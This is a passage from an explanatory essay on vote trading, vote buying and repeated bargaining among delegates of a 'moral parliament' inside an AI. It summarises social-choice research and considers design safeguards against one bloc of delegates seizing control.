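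The outcome without trades is the Condorcet winner. Delegates 2 and 3 first trade votes on A and B, and delegates 4 and 5 respond with a trade that cancels the effect. Delegates 1 and 3 then trade votes on B and C, after which no group can gain by trading further. Delegate 2 gained 6 from the first trade but ends up with −7, its worst possible result.

Delegates 2, 4 and 5 all prefer the original outcome to the final one. Park would have expected this majority to reverse the result, but it can't, because the vote trades are permanent and delegate 3 now owns three of the five votes on B.

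The example also conflicts with Koehler's argument from the 1970s, in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox*, that the conditions for vote trading are the same as those that produce a majority cycle. If that held here, these delegates would have had no reason to trade, since they began at a Condorcet winner. But under Casella and Palfrey's rules, two delegates can trade without a majority's support.

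### Delegates that look ahead

The delegates so far have been short-sighted, since they judge each trade as if the vote came next. An earlier version of Casella and Palfrey's paper also analyzes farsighted delegates, who look at where a whole sequence of trades will end. A delegate joins such a sequence only if it prefers the final outcome to the one it would get if trading stopped just before its own trade. Casella and Palfrey found that foresight makes matters worse in two ways, though one might expect it to help delegates avoid trades like the one that backfired on delegate 2.

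One problem is that trading may never reach a stable allocation. In an example with five delegates and two issues, only issue B passes at the start. Delegates 1 and 3 can gain from a trade that makes A pass instead of B, and delegates 2 and 4 can then gain from a trade that brings B back. Short-sighted delegates would make both trades and then stop. If delegates 1 and 3 are farsighted, they have no reason to start this sequence, since it ends with the outcome they already had. But the starting point isn't stable, because they could gain from the first trade alone, and the position after that trade isn't stable either. Farsighted delegates therefore can't reach a stable allocation from this starting point.

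Foresight can also draw delegates away from a good outcome that short-sighted delegates would have left alone:

| | Delegate 1 | Delegate 2 | Delegate 3 | Delegate 4 | Delegate 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A passes | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Only B passes | −2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Both pass | −1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | −3 |

Without trading, both issues pass, and this outcome is the Condorcet winner. Short-sighted delegates would not trade. But delegate 4 wants B to pass without A, so it gives its vote on B to delegate 5, which opposes B, in exchange for delegate 5's vote on A. B now fails, and delegate 4's payoff drops from 1 to −1. Delegates 3 and 5 also prefer B alone to A alone, so they then give delegate 4 all their votes. Delegate 4 now controls both issues, and it passes B and rejects A.

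Delegate 3 starts with 3 and ends with 2. It cooperates because delegate 4 has already made the alternative worse. This partly resembles the blackmail that Bostrom wanted to forbid in a moral parliament, although delegate 4 never makes a threat and every exchange is voluntary.

Casella and Palfrey also showed that farsighted delegates can end at a Condorcet winner only if they don't trade at all. Such delegates trade only to reach an outcome they prefer to the starting one, so a sequence of their trades can never end back at the no-trade outcome. By Park's argument, no other outcome can be a Condorcet winner. Casella and Macé caution that these conclusions depend on one definition of foresight, which did not fit how human subjects behaved in the laboratory. Delegates inside an AI might be able to plan further ahead than those subjects did.

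### When a trade helps the group as a whole

Constructed examples show what can happen but not how often. *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems* (Jones, 2024) estimates how often a trade benefits the group as a whole. In its model, a group of voters, usually eleven, decides two issues, and each voter's value on each issue lies between −1 and 1. Two voters can swap a vote on one issue for a vote on the other. They know how preferences are distributed across the group but not what their partner wants, so a swap may make no difference. Jones worked out which swaps rational voters would offer and measured group welfare by adding up everyone's values.

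If all values between −1 and 1 are equally likely, voters offer their vote on whichever issue they care about less. Only one in nine of these trades can be expected to benefit the group.

The figure is low because of the harm to outsiders. A voter's stake is the size of its value, so values of 0.8 and −0.8 both give a stake of 0.8. Each changed result harms one more outsider than it helps, so when two results change, the outsiders together lose two average stakes, or 1. The trader's partner gains the difference between its own two stakes, which averages one third. The group therefore benefits only if the trader's own stakes in the two issues differ by more than two thirds.

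The same calculation explains why trading does better in groups that care less:

| Strength of feeling in the group | Average stake | Difference a trader needs | Trades that help the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 0.50 | 0.67 | 11% |
| Mostly weak | 0.33 | 0.40 | 24.5% |
| Mostly strong | 0.67 | 1.07 | None |

Two stakes can never differ by more than 1, so no trade helps a group whose members mostly feel strongly. This is a problem for a parliament of moral theories, because many of them imply that their disagreements are very serious.

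Jones also found a case where about 95 per cent of trades benefit the group. About half the voters mildly favour each issue and the other half strongly oppose it, and trading gives the opponents more votes where they need them. The gains shrink when everyone can trade at once, because any one trade is then less likely to affect the result. With preferences from a survey of American voters on economic inequality and government regulation, 38.5 per cent of trades were beneficial.

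Jones needs a common scale to add up values across voters, but a moral parliament is supposed to work without one. So his percentages don't apply directly to delegates of rival moral theories. Counting the outsiders a trade harms and helps requires no common scale, but the count alone can't show whether the trade did more harm than good.

### An agenda that makes everyone lose

Delegates can reach a Pareto-inferior outcome without trading if someone else decides what they vote on. *Slicing and Bundling* (Câmara and Eguia, 2017) studies a proposer who has no vote but writes the bills. The proposer wants to pass three policies, on education, gun control and taxes. Each policy is worth 3 to one of three voters and −2 to each of the other two.

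In separate votes, all three policies fail by two to one. A single bill containing all three would cost every voter 1, so it fails unanimously. If the proposer combines two whole policies, the bill passes, but the third policy is left over and fails. To pass everything, the proposer cuts each policy in half and combines the halves into three bills:

| Bill | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
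| Half of education, half of gun control | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Half of education, half of taxes | 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Half of gun control, half of taxes | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Every bill passes by two votes to one, and every voter ends up losing 1 overall. As in Riker and Brams's example, each bill gives two voters a small gain and the third a loss larger than their combined gain. The voters in this model know exactly what is coming, but that doesn't help them. A voter who opposed a bill that benefits them would lose that bill's gain of 0.5, and the other bills would still pass.

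Câmara and Eguia proved that under simple majority rule and some mild conditions, the bills that pass always leave a majority no better off than if nothing had passed. If a majority were better off, the proposer could use up that majority's gains by adding more of the policies the majority dislikes.

They suggest two remedies, requiring unanimity or limiting the proposer to one bill. Both are sure to help if all the voters rank the policies in the same order, but delegates of rival moral theories are unlikely to do so. Requiring unanimity works in the example above because no combination of the policies is acceptable to all three voters. The one-bill limit is less reliable. The proposer could write a bill with all of education, all of gun control and half of taxes. Voters 1 and 2 would break even, and the bill would pass because indifferent voters approve in this model. Voter 3 would lose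 2.5, more than the 1 it loses under the three bills.

### Who sets the agenda inside an AI

Bostrom left open who would decide where one proposal ends and the next begins. In an AI, that job might fall by default to whatever component generates plans for the delegates to vote on. This component might have full access to the delegates' values, as Câmara and Eguia's proposer does. If developers trained it to produce plans that the delegates approve, it could learn to divide and combine them much as that proposer does, even without hostile intent.

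Bundling issues at random is fairly harmless. Jones and colleagues simulated votes on random packages and scored the results from −1 to 1 according to whether the group lost or gained. The average was slightly above zero. But when the packages were chosen by an agenda setter who knew everyone's preferences and opposed the majority on every issue, the minority's position usually passed on almost all of the issues.

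A designer could let the delegates write the proposals. A delegate wouldn't propose a set of bills that made it worse off, but it could still exploit the others. Suppose voter 1 in Câmara and Eguia's example may propose one bill. Its best choice is all of education and two thirds of gun control. Voter 1 then gains about 1.7, voter 2 breaks even and voter 3 loses about 3.3. Even if the voters take turns, so that each is the proposer once, the partner once and the outsider once, each loses about 1.7 over the three rounds.

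Another safeguard would let any delegate demand a separate vote on each part of a proposal. All the half-policies would then fail, and nobody would lose anything. But the delegates would also lose the package of three proposals worth 5 and −2, from which they all gained. A final vote on everything together, with the no-trade outcome as the alternative, would reject the half-policies and keep the package. It would also bring Riker and Brams's delegates from 0 back to 2, since all three would vote for the no-trade outcome. It wouldn't help the utilitarian when it was at −8, because the other two delegates had 5 each and would vote to keep the trades.

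## Theory: whether one bloc can buy control from its rivals

A delegate that trades votes for votes loses influence on one issue as it gains influence on another. If it can instead offer money, or anything else its rivals want, it can keep its own votes and add theirs. That makes it much easier for one bloc to buy control, although a bloc can also gain control when delegates trade only votes.

### What votes alone can buy

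Casella and Palfrey observed that total control by one delegate is stable, which left open whether trades can lead to it. A variation on one of their examples shows that trades can. Five delegates face two issues, and both pass if nobody trades.

| | Delegate 1 | Delegate 2 | Delegate 3 | Delegate 4 | Delegate 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if A passes | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Value if B passes | −1 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
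| *Total if both pass* | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| *Total if both fail* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Delegates 3 and 4 swap votes so that both issues fail. In the original example, delegates 1 and 2 respond with another swap, and both issues pass again. But the rules also let a delegate give votes away, as long as it prefers the outcome that follows. Delegates 1 and 2 could therefore give all their votes to delegate 5, which would hold three of the five votes on each issue and pass both. All three would gain, and delegate 5 would control the whole agenda.

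This takeover doesn't hurt delegates 1 and 2, because they get the same result as they would from their own swap. In general, every delegate that joins the final trade must prefer the new controller's favourite outcome to the one it would otherwise get, but the other delegates don't have to agree. Here, delegates 3 and 4 drop back to −1, and none of their remaining votes can change a result.

A stricter rule would allow only one-for-one vote swaps. A bloc's total number of votes would then never change, which limits how many issues it can control. Suppose a parliament of 101 delegates faces 100 issues, and one bloc has 40 seats. The bloc has 4,000 votes in total and needs 51 on an issue to control it outright. It could control at most 78 issues, and only by giving up nearly all its votes on the other 22. Controlling all 100 would take 5,100 votes, which a bloc has only if it holds a majority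 of the seats, so a minority can't gain control of every issue through such swaps. It could still control most of the agenda if the other delegates cared mainly about the 22 issues it gave up.

This kind of control also ends with the agenda, because ballots, unlike a currency, don't carry over to the next one. Each ballot counts on one issue, so a delegate that controls today's agenda starts the next with a single vote per issue.

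### Why no price clears the market

In a vote market, voters sell votes for something other than votes. Economists first asked whether such a market could have a price at which the number of votes for sale equals the number that buyers want. Casella and Macé illustrate the difficulty with an example of three voters. Ann and Alex prefer option A, worth 12 to Ann and 10 to Alex. Bob prefers option B, worth 30 to him. Each voter gets nothing from the option they don't prefer.

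Option A wins by two votes to one, although B is worth more in total. If Bob paid Ann and Alex 13 each for their votes, all three would be better off than under A. But Bob needs only one more vote, so he has no reason to buy two.

| Price of a vote | Votes for sale | Votes Bob wants |
|---|---|---|
| Above 30 | At least two | None |
| Between 12 and 30 | Two | One |
| Between 10 and 12 | Two | One |
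| Below 10 | None | One |

At a price of 11, Ann would rather keep her vote if it could still save option A. But once Alex sells, Bob has a majority and Ann's vote is worthless, so she tries to sell too. Supply never equals demand, because the value of a vote depends on who holds the others.

If Bob simply bought Alex's vote for 11, Bob would gain 19 and Alex would gain 1. Ann would lose 12 and receive nothing, despite being willing to sell. As in vote-for-vote trading, the loss falls on a delegate outside the trade.

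### One buyer takes the whole issue

In *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes*, Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey (2012) work around the lack of an equilibrium price by letting voters choose at random between buying and selling, and requiring supply to equal demand only on average. If actual supply and demand differ, a lottery decides whose orders go through.

In the example, Alex offers his vote, Bob tries to buy one, and Ann is equally likely to do either. If all three know which option the others prefer, the price is 6. Bob gets a second vote three times out of four, and Ann gets one the rest of the time. The expected total value is 28, compared with 22 under majority rule. But the voters would behave the same way if B were worth only 15 to Bob. The expected total would then be 16.75, which is lower than under majority rule.

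The same pattern holds in larger groups, where Casella and colleagues assume each voter is equally likely to favour either option. Everyone except the two voters who care most offers to sell. Those two either sell or try to buy enough votes for a majority, since fewer would not help them. Whenever votes are traded, one voter ends up with a majority of the votes. Casella and colleagues proved that with three voters this is the only equilibrium with trade, but left open whether larger groups have others.

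Control is also fairly cheap. When one voter cares clearly more than the rest, the price of a vote is the issue's value to the runner-up divided by one more than the number of voters. In a parliament of 101 delegates, the 50 extra votes needed for a majority would cost about half of what the issue is worth to the runner-up. The price doesn't depend on how much the other 99 delegates stand to lose.

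In large enough groups, the market always does worse than majority rule on average. With 101 voters, each gets the result it wants about 54 per cent of the time in an ordinary vote. In the market, each voter has a 1 in 101 chance of being in control and otherwise agrees with the controller half the time, which gives about 50.5 per cent. For the market to match majority rule, the voter who cares most would have to care at least eight times as much as the average.

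These figures assume that nobody knows in advance which side has the majority. *Democracy Undone* (Casella and Turban, 2014) studies the case in which everyone knows. On each side, the voter who cares most tries to buy a majority, and all the others offer to sell. Each buyer will buy even from allies, who would otherwise sell to the opposing buyer. The contest is then between two individuals, so the size of their groups hardly matters. The minority always wins more often than it would if the decision went to the side with more at stake. As the electorate grows, the minority's chance of winning approaches one half, however small the minority is.

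If a tenth of a very large parliament opposed a proposal and both sides cared equally on average, an ordinary vote would satisfy nine tenths of the delegates, while the market would satisfy half on average. The market would protect minorities far more than their numbers or their stakes could justify.

But the theorem might not apply to many votes in a moral parliament. It requires that no side has several members who all care much more than anyone on the other side. Delegates of the same value system care equally, so the twenty No Pork delegates at Kira's dinner could easily violate this. They would also have no reason to bid separately. Casella, Palfrey and Turban compared an open market with bargaining between the leaders of two groups. Under bargaining, the minority wins too rarely, rather than too often as in the market, but trading still improves on an ordinary vote. Laboratory experiments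 supported both predictions. A designer who wanted a vote market would therefore probably do better to have each value system negotiate as a unit.

### Control for almost nothing

In these markets, the buyer at least pays a price that reflects what someone else would have bid. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that a buyer without competitors can take over a committee at no cost by offering to pay more for votes that prove decisive. An earlier version of the paper (2004) illustrates this method with a property developer and three neighbours, but the method works just as well on five delegates.

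Suppose a buyer wants the parliament to pass a proposal that would leave each of its five delegates worse off by 10. The buyer offers each delegate 0.01 for voting yes, plus 10 if its vote is pivotal, meaning that exactly three delegates voted yes.

| Other delegates voting yes | Payoff from voting no | Payoff from voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 0 | 0.01 |
| Two | 0 | 0.01 |
| Three or four | −10 | −9.99 |

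Voting yes is better in every row, so the proposal passes by five votes to none, and no vote is pivotal. The buyer pays 0.05 in total, and the delegates lose almost 50 between them.

Discussion doesn't help the delegates unless they can make binding agreements, because each one would still gain by breaking a promise to vote no. A delegate with sole power over the decision would have demanded at least 10. The buyer can get the parliament for less because no delegate can avoid the loss by refusing.

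Dal Bó's buyer is an outsider with no vote. A bloc with its own seats could make the same offers and would need fewer votes from the others. It would have to convince them that it could pay, because it would owe about 30 if exactly three voted yes, even though it expects to spend almost nothing.

The first version of *Bribing Voters* (2000) reaches a more worrying conclusion for a parliament that meets repeatedly. If a committee chooses a policy through a series of votes between pairs of options, a buyer can rig every round and get the most extreme policy it wants.

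Several defences raise the price. If the vote must be unanimous, every yes vote is pivotal, so the buyer must pay the full 50. If individual votes are secret and payments can depend only on the result, the buyer must fully compensate three delegates, at a cost of 30. The price also rises if delegates object to voting yes as well as to the result. If voting yes made each delegate worse off by 2, the buyer would need to pay all five that amount, or 10 in total. Dal Bó also considers letting a single delegate insist on unanimity before the main vote, which prevents purchases that would harm the delegates more than they benefit the buyer. The serious drawback in a moral parliament is that one delegate could use this power to block anything.

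Secrecy may be the easiest of these defences to build into an AI, since the software could count the votes without revealing them. It would also have to hide the totals, because a buyer could otherwise tie payments to the vote margin.

### Buying delegates one at a time

A buyer can succeed with simpler offers. *Sequential Vote Buying* (Chen and Zápal, 2019) models a leader who approaches committee members one at a time and offers each a payment for its vote. Everyone can see the earlier offers, and the leader cannot return to a member who has refused.

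Suppose the five delegates would again lose 10 each, the buyer needs three votes, and the proposal is worth 31 to the buyer. The buyer promises to pay when the vote takes place. The first delegate knows that if it refuses, the buyer can still get three votes from the other four, because even paying three delegates in full would cost only 30. A refusal would only delay the result, so a patient delegate will sell its vote for almost nothing. The next two delegates are just as easy to replace. Chen and Zápal proved that with promises of this kind, the proposal passes only if the buyer's gain exceeds the combined losses of the least opposed members it needs. The buyer still pays those members almost nothing.

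Paying up front lets a buyer with less to gain take over. Suppose the proposal is worth only 15 to the buyer. If the first delegate refused, getting three votes from the remaining four would cost 20, so the buyer would give up. The buyer therefore needs the first delegate's vote and pays 10 for it. Once that money is spent, the buyer needs two more votes to gain the full 15. It could get them for 10 even if the next delegate refused, so that delegate can't stop the proposal and accepts almost nothing, as does the last. In total, the buyer spends about 10 to pass a proposal that costs the delegates 50.

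These results depend on how patient the delegates are. Refusing an offer postpones the loss, and an impatient delegate would want to be paid to give up that delay. Software delegates could probably answer offers within moments, so refusing would delay the loss very little and the price would stay close to zero.

### A rival that bids last

Buying control costs much more when a rival can also buy votes. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) models two buyers who bid in turn, and the losing side always gets a last chance to break up the winner's coalition. It finds that the first buyer often spends less by buying more votes than a majority requires.

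*Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (Fehrler and Schneider, 2019) sets out the logic. Suppose five delegates don't care about a proposal. One buyer pays for votes to pass it, and a rival would then pay up to 12 to defeat it. If the first buyer has three votes, the rival needs to buy back only one, so the first buyer must pay each of the three delegates at least 12. If the first buyer has four votes, the rival must buy back two.

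| Votes bought | Votes the rival must buy back | Payment per vote | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | One | 12 | 36 |
| Four | Two | 6 | 24 |
| Five | Three | 4 | 20 |

Buying all five votes costs less than buying three. If each delegate also disliked voting for the proposal and wanted an extra 5 to do so, the totals for three, four and five votes would be 51, 44 and 45, making four votes the cheapest. A large majority for a proposal is therefore weak evidence that the delegates like it. Dal Bó's buyer is an even clearer example, getting a unanimous vote for a proposal that everyone opposes.

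The first buyer needs a considerably larger stake than its rival. Here it must be willing to spend 20 to defeat an opponent who would spend 12. If it isn't, it makes no offers and the existing arrangement survives. Giving opponents of a change the last bid might therefore protect a parliament against takeovers, if those opponents have something to bid with. Fehrler and Schneider note the objection that real lobbies may have no reason to wait their turn, but an AI's procedure could impose the bidding order.

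### Promises tied to the result

Payments can also produce the efficient outcomes that Buchanan and Tullock hoped vote trading would produce. In *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency* (Lazrak and Zhang, 2025), committee members keep their own votes but promise each other transfers that depend only on whether a reform passes. Any group of members can respond with new promises. If the reform's total benefits exceed its total costs, it passes in every equilibrium that no group can upset.

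In the example of Ann, Alex and Bob, Bob can promise 12 to Ann and 10 to Alex if B wins. He keeps 8, and the other two are no worse off. Promising 10 to Alex alone wouldn't work, because Ann would then offer Alex a little more to vote for A. In the market, Bob could ignore Ann once he had bought Alex's vote, but here he has to account for her losses because she can make a counter-offer.

Bob must promise a total of 22, but the theory doesn't determine how Ann and Alex divide it. One of them could make a profit and the other a loss, so a delegate's protection still depends partly on its bargaining skill.

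The same reasoning suggests a way for delegates to defeat Dal Bó's buyer. If they stand to lose 50 between them and the buyer stands to gain less than 50, they could outbid the buyer by making binding promises to reward one another if the proposal fails. They would have to coordinate and be sure that nobody will withdraw a promise without the recipient's consent. Lazrak and Zhang show that without a rule requiring that consent, there may be no stable outcome.

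### What delegates could pay with

An AI's delegates have no money of their own, so a vote market could exist only if the designer gave them something to trade for votes or they found something themselves. Lazrak and Zhang count favours and commitments to future actions as possible payments. The claims that follow about currencies inside an AI are inferences from the models.

Computing time is an obvious thing to trade for votes. Delegates could use it to look for new options, predict consequences and prepare arguments, all of which would also make them better bargainers. A delegate that traded away computing time for votes would therefore weaken itself in later negotiations, and a bloc that acquired it would gain an advantage that grew with each deal.

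If value systems buy votes with a resource budget, such as money or energy for their projects, a bloc's power to buy control is limited because its spending goes to its rivals. Suppose one bloc has 60 units and its rivals have 40. If the bloc spends 30 on votes, it has 30 left and its rivals have 70, so they can outbid it next time. This protection fails if the bloc can buy votes without paying much, as the buyers in Dal Bó and in Chen and Zápal can. It also fails if the parliament votes on how to divide future budgets. A bloc could buy a majority for that vote, award itself the next budget, and use it to buy the rest of the votes.

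A bloc can trade promises of future votes without a separate currency. If each promised vote buys one vote today, the bloc must give back as much voting power as it takes, and the earlier limit on swaps still applies over the long run. The bloc could escape this limit by first buying control of the rules and then cancelling the votes it owes. If the AI is building its successor, the bloc could buy the votes it needs with promises about a later parliament in which the sellers would have no seats.

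A common currency also brings back a problem that the parliament was meant to avoid, which is comparing moral theories on a common scale. The total gains and losses above are sums of how much of the currency each voter would be willing to give up. This measure favours theories with the largest budgets and those with the most use for the currency. A theory that only forbids certain acts might have little use for computing time, yet have a great deal at stake in a vote.

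### Delegates that care about one issue

A delegate that cares about only one issue is well placed to trade votes for votes. In the parliament with 101 delegates and 100 issues, it has 99 votes it doesn't need. Swapping 50 of them one for one would give it a majority on the issue it cares about. A delegate that cares equally about every issue can't do this without giving up something it values just as much.

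As in any vote trade, the advantage depends on how close the vote is. If the single-minded delegate's side is losing 80 to 21, it needs thirty votes from the other side, and no single swap changes the result.

In a vote market, a single-minded delegate could sell its spare votes and spend the proceeds on its own issue. If the runner-up on every issue valued winning at 100, each vote would sell for about 1, and roughly half of the votes the delegate offered would find buyers. It would collect about 49 from the other 99 issues, roughly what a majority on its own issue would cost. It could still lose to another single-minded delegate on the other side, since the two would bid against each other.

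The larger harm may be to the rest of the parliament. Single-minded delegates will trade their other votes to anyone, so a bloc that wants control of everything else would naturally get votes from them. These delegates are also at risk, because once rivals know that a delegate will give up almost anything to win one issue, they have a reason to put that issue back on the agenda and demand more votes in return.

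A delegate with one demand can sometimes get what it wants without giving anything up. Casella and Macé describe a model by Rafael Hortala-Vallve (2011) with three legislators who look ahead. Only the first wants one issue to pass, and only the second wants the other. The third dislikes both, but dislikes the second legislator's issue more. In one equilibrium, the third votes for the first legislator's issue and receives nothing in return, because this prevents an outcome in which both issues pass. Only the first legislator's issue then passes. A value system whose single demand matters little to the others could benefit in the same way, but one that wants to ban something the AI does every day would more likely fail, as the second legislator does.

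## Theory: whether repeated trading makes one majority permanent

Suppose each of three delegates gains 5 if their own proposal passes and loses 2 for each of the others that passes. If all three pass, each delegate ends up with 1. Delegates 1 and 2 can do better by agreeing to pass only their two proposals, which gives each of them 3 and leaves delegate 3 with −4.

Suppose the parliament meets repeatedly and the same three proposals come up each time, as they might if each were a claim on the AI's yearly budget. Delegates 1 and 2 would like to repeat their pact at every session, and delegate 3 would like to break it up.

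### Delegate 3's counter-offer

Delegate 3 can offer to vote for proposal 1 if delegate 1 stops supporting proposal 2. Only proposal 1 then passes, so delegate 1 goes from 3 to 5 and delegate 3 goes from −4 to −2. Delegate 2 now also has −2, so it gains by making a pact with delegate 3, and that pact leaves delegate 1 with −4. Delegate 1 can then make the same kind of offer that delegate 3 made.

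| Who makes the deal | Proposals that pass | Delegate 1 | Delegate 2 | Delegate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 | −4 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 only | 5 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | −4 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 only | −2 | 5 | −2 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 | 3 | −4 | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 only | −2 | −2 | 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 | −4 |

After six new deals the delegates are back where they started. If each outcome lasted for one session, every delegate would average 0.5 per session. That is half what they would get by passing everything, but delegate 3 would much prefer it to losing 4 every session.

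Delegate 3 offers to vote for a proposal it dislikes and gets no support for its own. It makes this seemingly generous offer for the same reason as the third legislator in Hortala-Vallve's model in *Generous Legislators?* (2011).

Such offers can break any pact whose members are free to leave. If delegates can sign a binding pact with no end date, the first pair to sign can rule for good, because neither member could accept a better offer later. The delegates might still bid before anyone signs, but the table shows that the bidding has no natural end. The values don't favour any pair over another, so the winners could be the two that sign fastest.

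### Trading and majority cycles

In the 1970s several theorists concluded that vote trading and majority cycles occur together. The example of the three delegates shows why. Two of the three oppose each proposal, so a majority would rather drop any proposal that passes. Majorities can therefore always return the parliament to the outcome in which everything fails. But delegates 1 and 2 are also a majority, and they prefer their pact to that outcome. This creates a cycle from nothing passing to the pact, then to proposal 1 alone, then back to nothing passing.

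Miller (1992) gives the general version in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*. If delegates value each issue independently, a series of majority votes can lead from any outcome to the one where the majority wins on every issue. If some majority prefers another outcome to that one, majority preferences must form a cycle. Miller calls such a majority a coalition of minorities, because its members combine their votes to win issues on which most of the parliament opposes them.

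Peter Bernholz showed in 1973 that vote trading implies a cycle, and Koehler went further by arguing that the conditions for the two are identical. Thomas Schwartz also connected trading with cycles. Koehler added in a footnote that the claim was about logic, so real legislators need not start switching frantically whenever they trade. Casella and Macé explain that majority cycles and endless trading need not go together when trades are binding and traders are short-sighted. A designer who found a majority cycle among an AI's delegates therefore couldn't conclude that their coalitions would keep changing.

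Miller (1983) argued in *Pluralism and Social Choice* that cycles, which most of this literature treats as a defect, may help keep a political system stable. If no outcome is safe, the losers have a reason to keep taking part, because they may be able to split the majority next time. An AI's delegates can't walk out or rebel, but a cycle could still benefit them. Of the three delegates, Delegate 3 averages 0.5 if the deals keep changing and −4 if they stop at the wrong moment.

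Miller's later paper proves that a cycle in the majority's ranking rules out permanent losers, in the sense that every delegate is on the winning side of at least one comparison between two outcomes. If a delegate lost every comparison, the majority's ranking would be the exact reverse of that delegate's. A single delegate's ranking can't contain a cycle, so the majority's couldn't either. The proof doesn't show that the parliament will ever vote on a comparison that a given delegate would win, and a binding pact could prevent it from doing so.

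Real committees seem to cycle much less than the theory suggests they could. Grofman and Uhlaner, in *Metapreferences and reasons for stability*, note that majority cycles should be common but that researchers almost never observe them. This may be because members of a majority look beyond the next deal.

### Why a member might refuse a better offer

Delegate 1 gains 2 by deserting delegate 2, but the next deal in the table leaves it with −4. If it expects that deal, it may prefer to stay with delegate 2.

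In *Coalitional Politics and Logrolling in Legislative Institutions*, Carrubba and Volden (2000) model legislators who vote on one another's proposals in turn, session after session. A legislator whose proposal has already passed would gain by voting against the remaining proposals, but the others could then vote down that legislator's proposals in later sessions. Legislators who care enough about future sessions therefore keep their vote-trading promises without any contract.

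The pact between delegates 1 and 2 can last for the same reason. Suppose proposal 1 comes up first and passes. Delegate 1 could then avoid a loss of 2 by voting against proposal 2. If this ended the pact and nothing passed afterwards, delegate 1 would forgo a gain of 3 at every later session. It keeps its promise as long as it values each session at least 40 per cent as much as the one before.

An agreement to pass all three proposals is harder to maintain. Delegate 1 could get 5 instead of 1 by voting against proposal 2, which would end the agreement before proposal 3 comes up. It would then lose 1 at each later session, so the agreement lasts only if delegate 1 values each session at least 80 per cent as much as the one before. Even then, the threat of collapse only deters a delegate from cheating alone, because delegates 1 and 2 could leave together, form their own pact and each get 3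 instead of 1.

Carrubba and Volden also let the legislature choose its own voting rule. In their model, legislators have reason to include everyone until they know who will be in the majority, and then to include as few as possible. The coalitions that form are just large enough to sustain cooperation, which can mean anything from a bare majority to the whole chamber. If a coalition has a spare member, a lone deserter can't defeat a bill and so gains nothing by deserting.

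All these promises depend on a next session. If delegates knew which session was the last, delegate 1 would have no reason in that session to vote for proposal 2 once its own had passed. Delegate 2 would foresee this and refuse to help with proposal 1. The pact could then fail in the session before that, and so on back to the first. An AI with a fixed retirement date might have this problem, though a binding contract would solve it.

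### A first pact that lasts forever

In many parliaments a decision stays in force until someone changes it. *Bargaining in Standing Committees* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2012) studies a committee of this kind that divides a fixed sum at every session. A randomly chosen member proposes a division, and the previous division applies again unless a majority accepts the new one.

In the main example, two of three members get a third of the sum each, the outsider gets a sixth, and the remaining sixth is wasted. Sharing the wasted sixth equally would benefit all three. But the two insiders expect any change to reopen the bargaining, with each facing a one-in-three chance of becoming the outsider in the next pact, which would then be permanent. If they care enough about the future, they refuse to share it, and the first pact lasts forever.

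Anesi and Seidmann prove that under any rule short of unanimity, sufficiently patient members can settle permanently on any division that gives something to at least a winning majority, even one that wastes almost the entire sum. Members can keep such a Pareto-inferior division simply because they fear the next round of bargaining, without the series of backfiring trades that Riker and Brams described.

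Their reasoning also applies to the three delegates. Suppose a randomly chosen delegate suggests which proposals should pass, and the last decision stands unless two delegates accept a new one. Suppose also that the delegates expect a new pact to form whenever one is broken, with each pair equally likely. A delegate that breaks a pact can then expect an average of two thirds per session afterwards. If delegate 1 accepted delegate 3's offer, it would get 5 once and then an average of two thirds per session, whereas staying gives it 3 every time. Delegate 1 refuses if it values each session at least 46 per cent as much as the one before. Delegate 3 could instead offer delegate 2 a pact, but delegate 2 already gets 3 and has no reason to switch.

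The delegate that happens to make the first proposal can choose its partner, so the permanent outsider may just be unlucky. Before the first proposal, each delegate expects an average of two thirds per session, less than the 1 it would get if they all agreed to pass everything. A contributor to *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* suggested that delegates should negotiate before they know which decisions will come up. This might lead these three to agree to pass everything. It would help a delegate less if that delegate already knew it was in a small minority on almost everything.

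### The same rules without a lasting majority

Kalandrakis (2001), in *On The Centrality of Policy Outcomes in Dynamic Majoritarian Bargaining Games*, found a very different result under almost the same rules. Three legislators divide a new dollar each session, and if a majority rejects the proposed division, the previous one applies again.

Suppose the last division was 70 cents, 30 cents and nothing. If either legislator with money proposes next, it takes the whole dollar with the support of the one who has nothing. That legislator accepts because it loses nothing, and because the new division leaves another legislator with nothing, whose support it can get for free when it gets to propose. If the legislator with nothing proposes, it keeps 70 cents and gives 30 to the one who had 30.

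From any starting point, one legislator gets the whole dollar after an average of at most two and a half sessions. After that, whoever proposes in a session takes the whole dollar. Coalitions don't last, because the legislators a majority excludes will accept the smallest share to join someone else's coalition. Over many sessions, each of the three legislators gets a third of the money.

In *Majority Rule Dynamics with Endogenous Status Quo*, Kalandrakis extends the result to larger committees and to members with unequal chances of proposing. From the third session on, the proposer takes everything. In an AI's parliament that worked this way, a value system's long-run share would depend on how often its delegates got to propose, and extra votes would be worth little. Value systems would take turns deciding alone, which might be tolerable for a yearly budget but would be dangerous for irreversible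 decisions.

Anesi and Seidmann note that their main example uses Kalandrakis's assumptions, except that the committee starts with nothing and may leave part of the sum unspent. The biggest difference is in what the members expect to happen if they change the current division. A summary of the published version, *Bargaining in Standing Committees with an Endogenous Default* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2015), describes the large number of possible equilibria as a serious challenge for predicting what such committees will do. A designer therefore couldn't tell from the voting rule and the delegates' values alone whether a majority would last.

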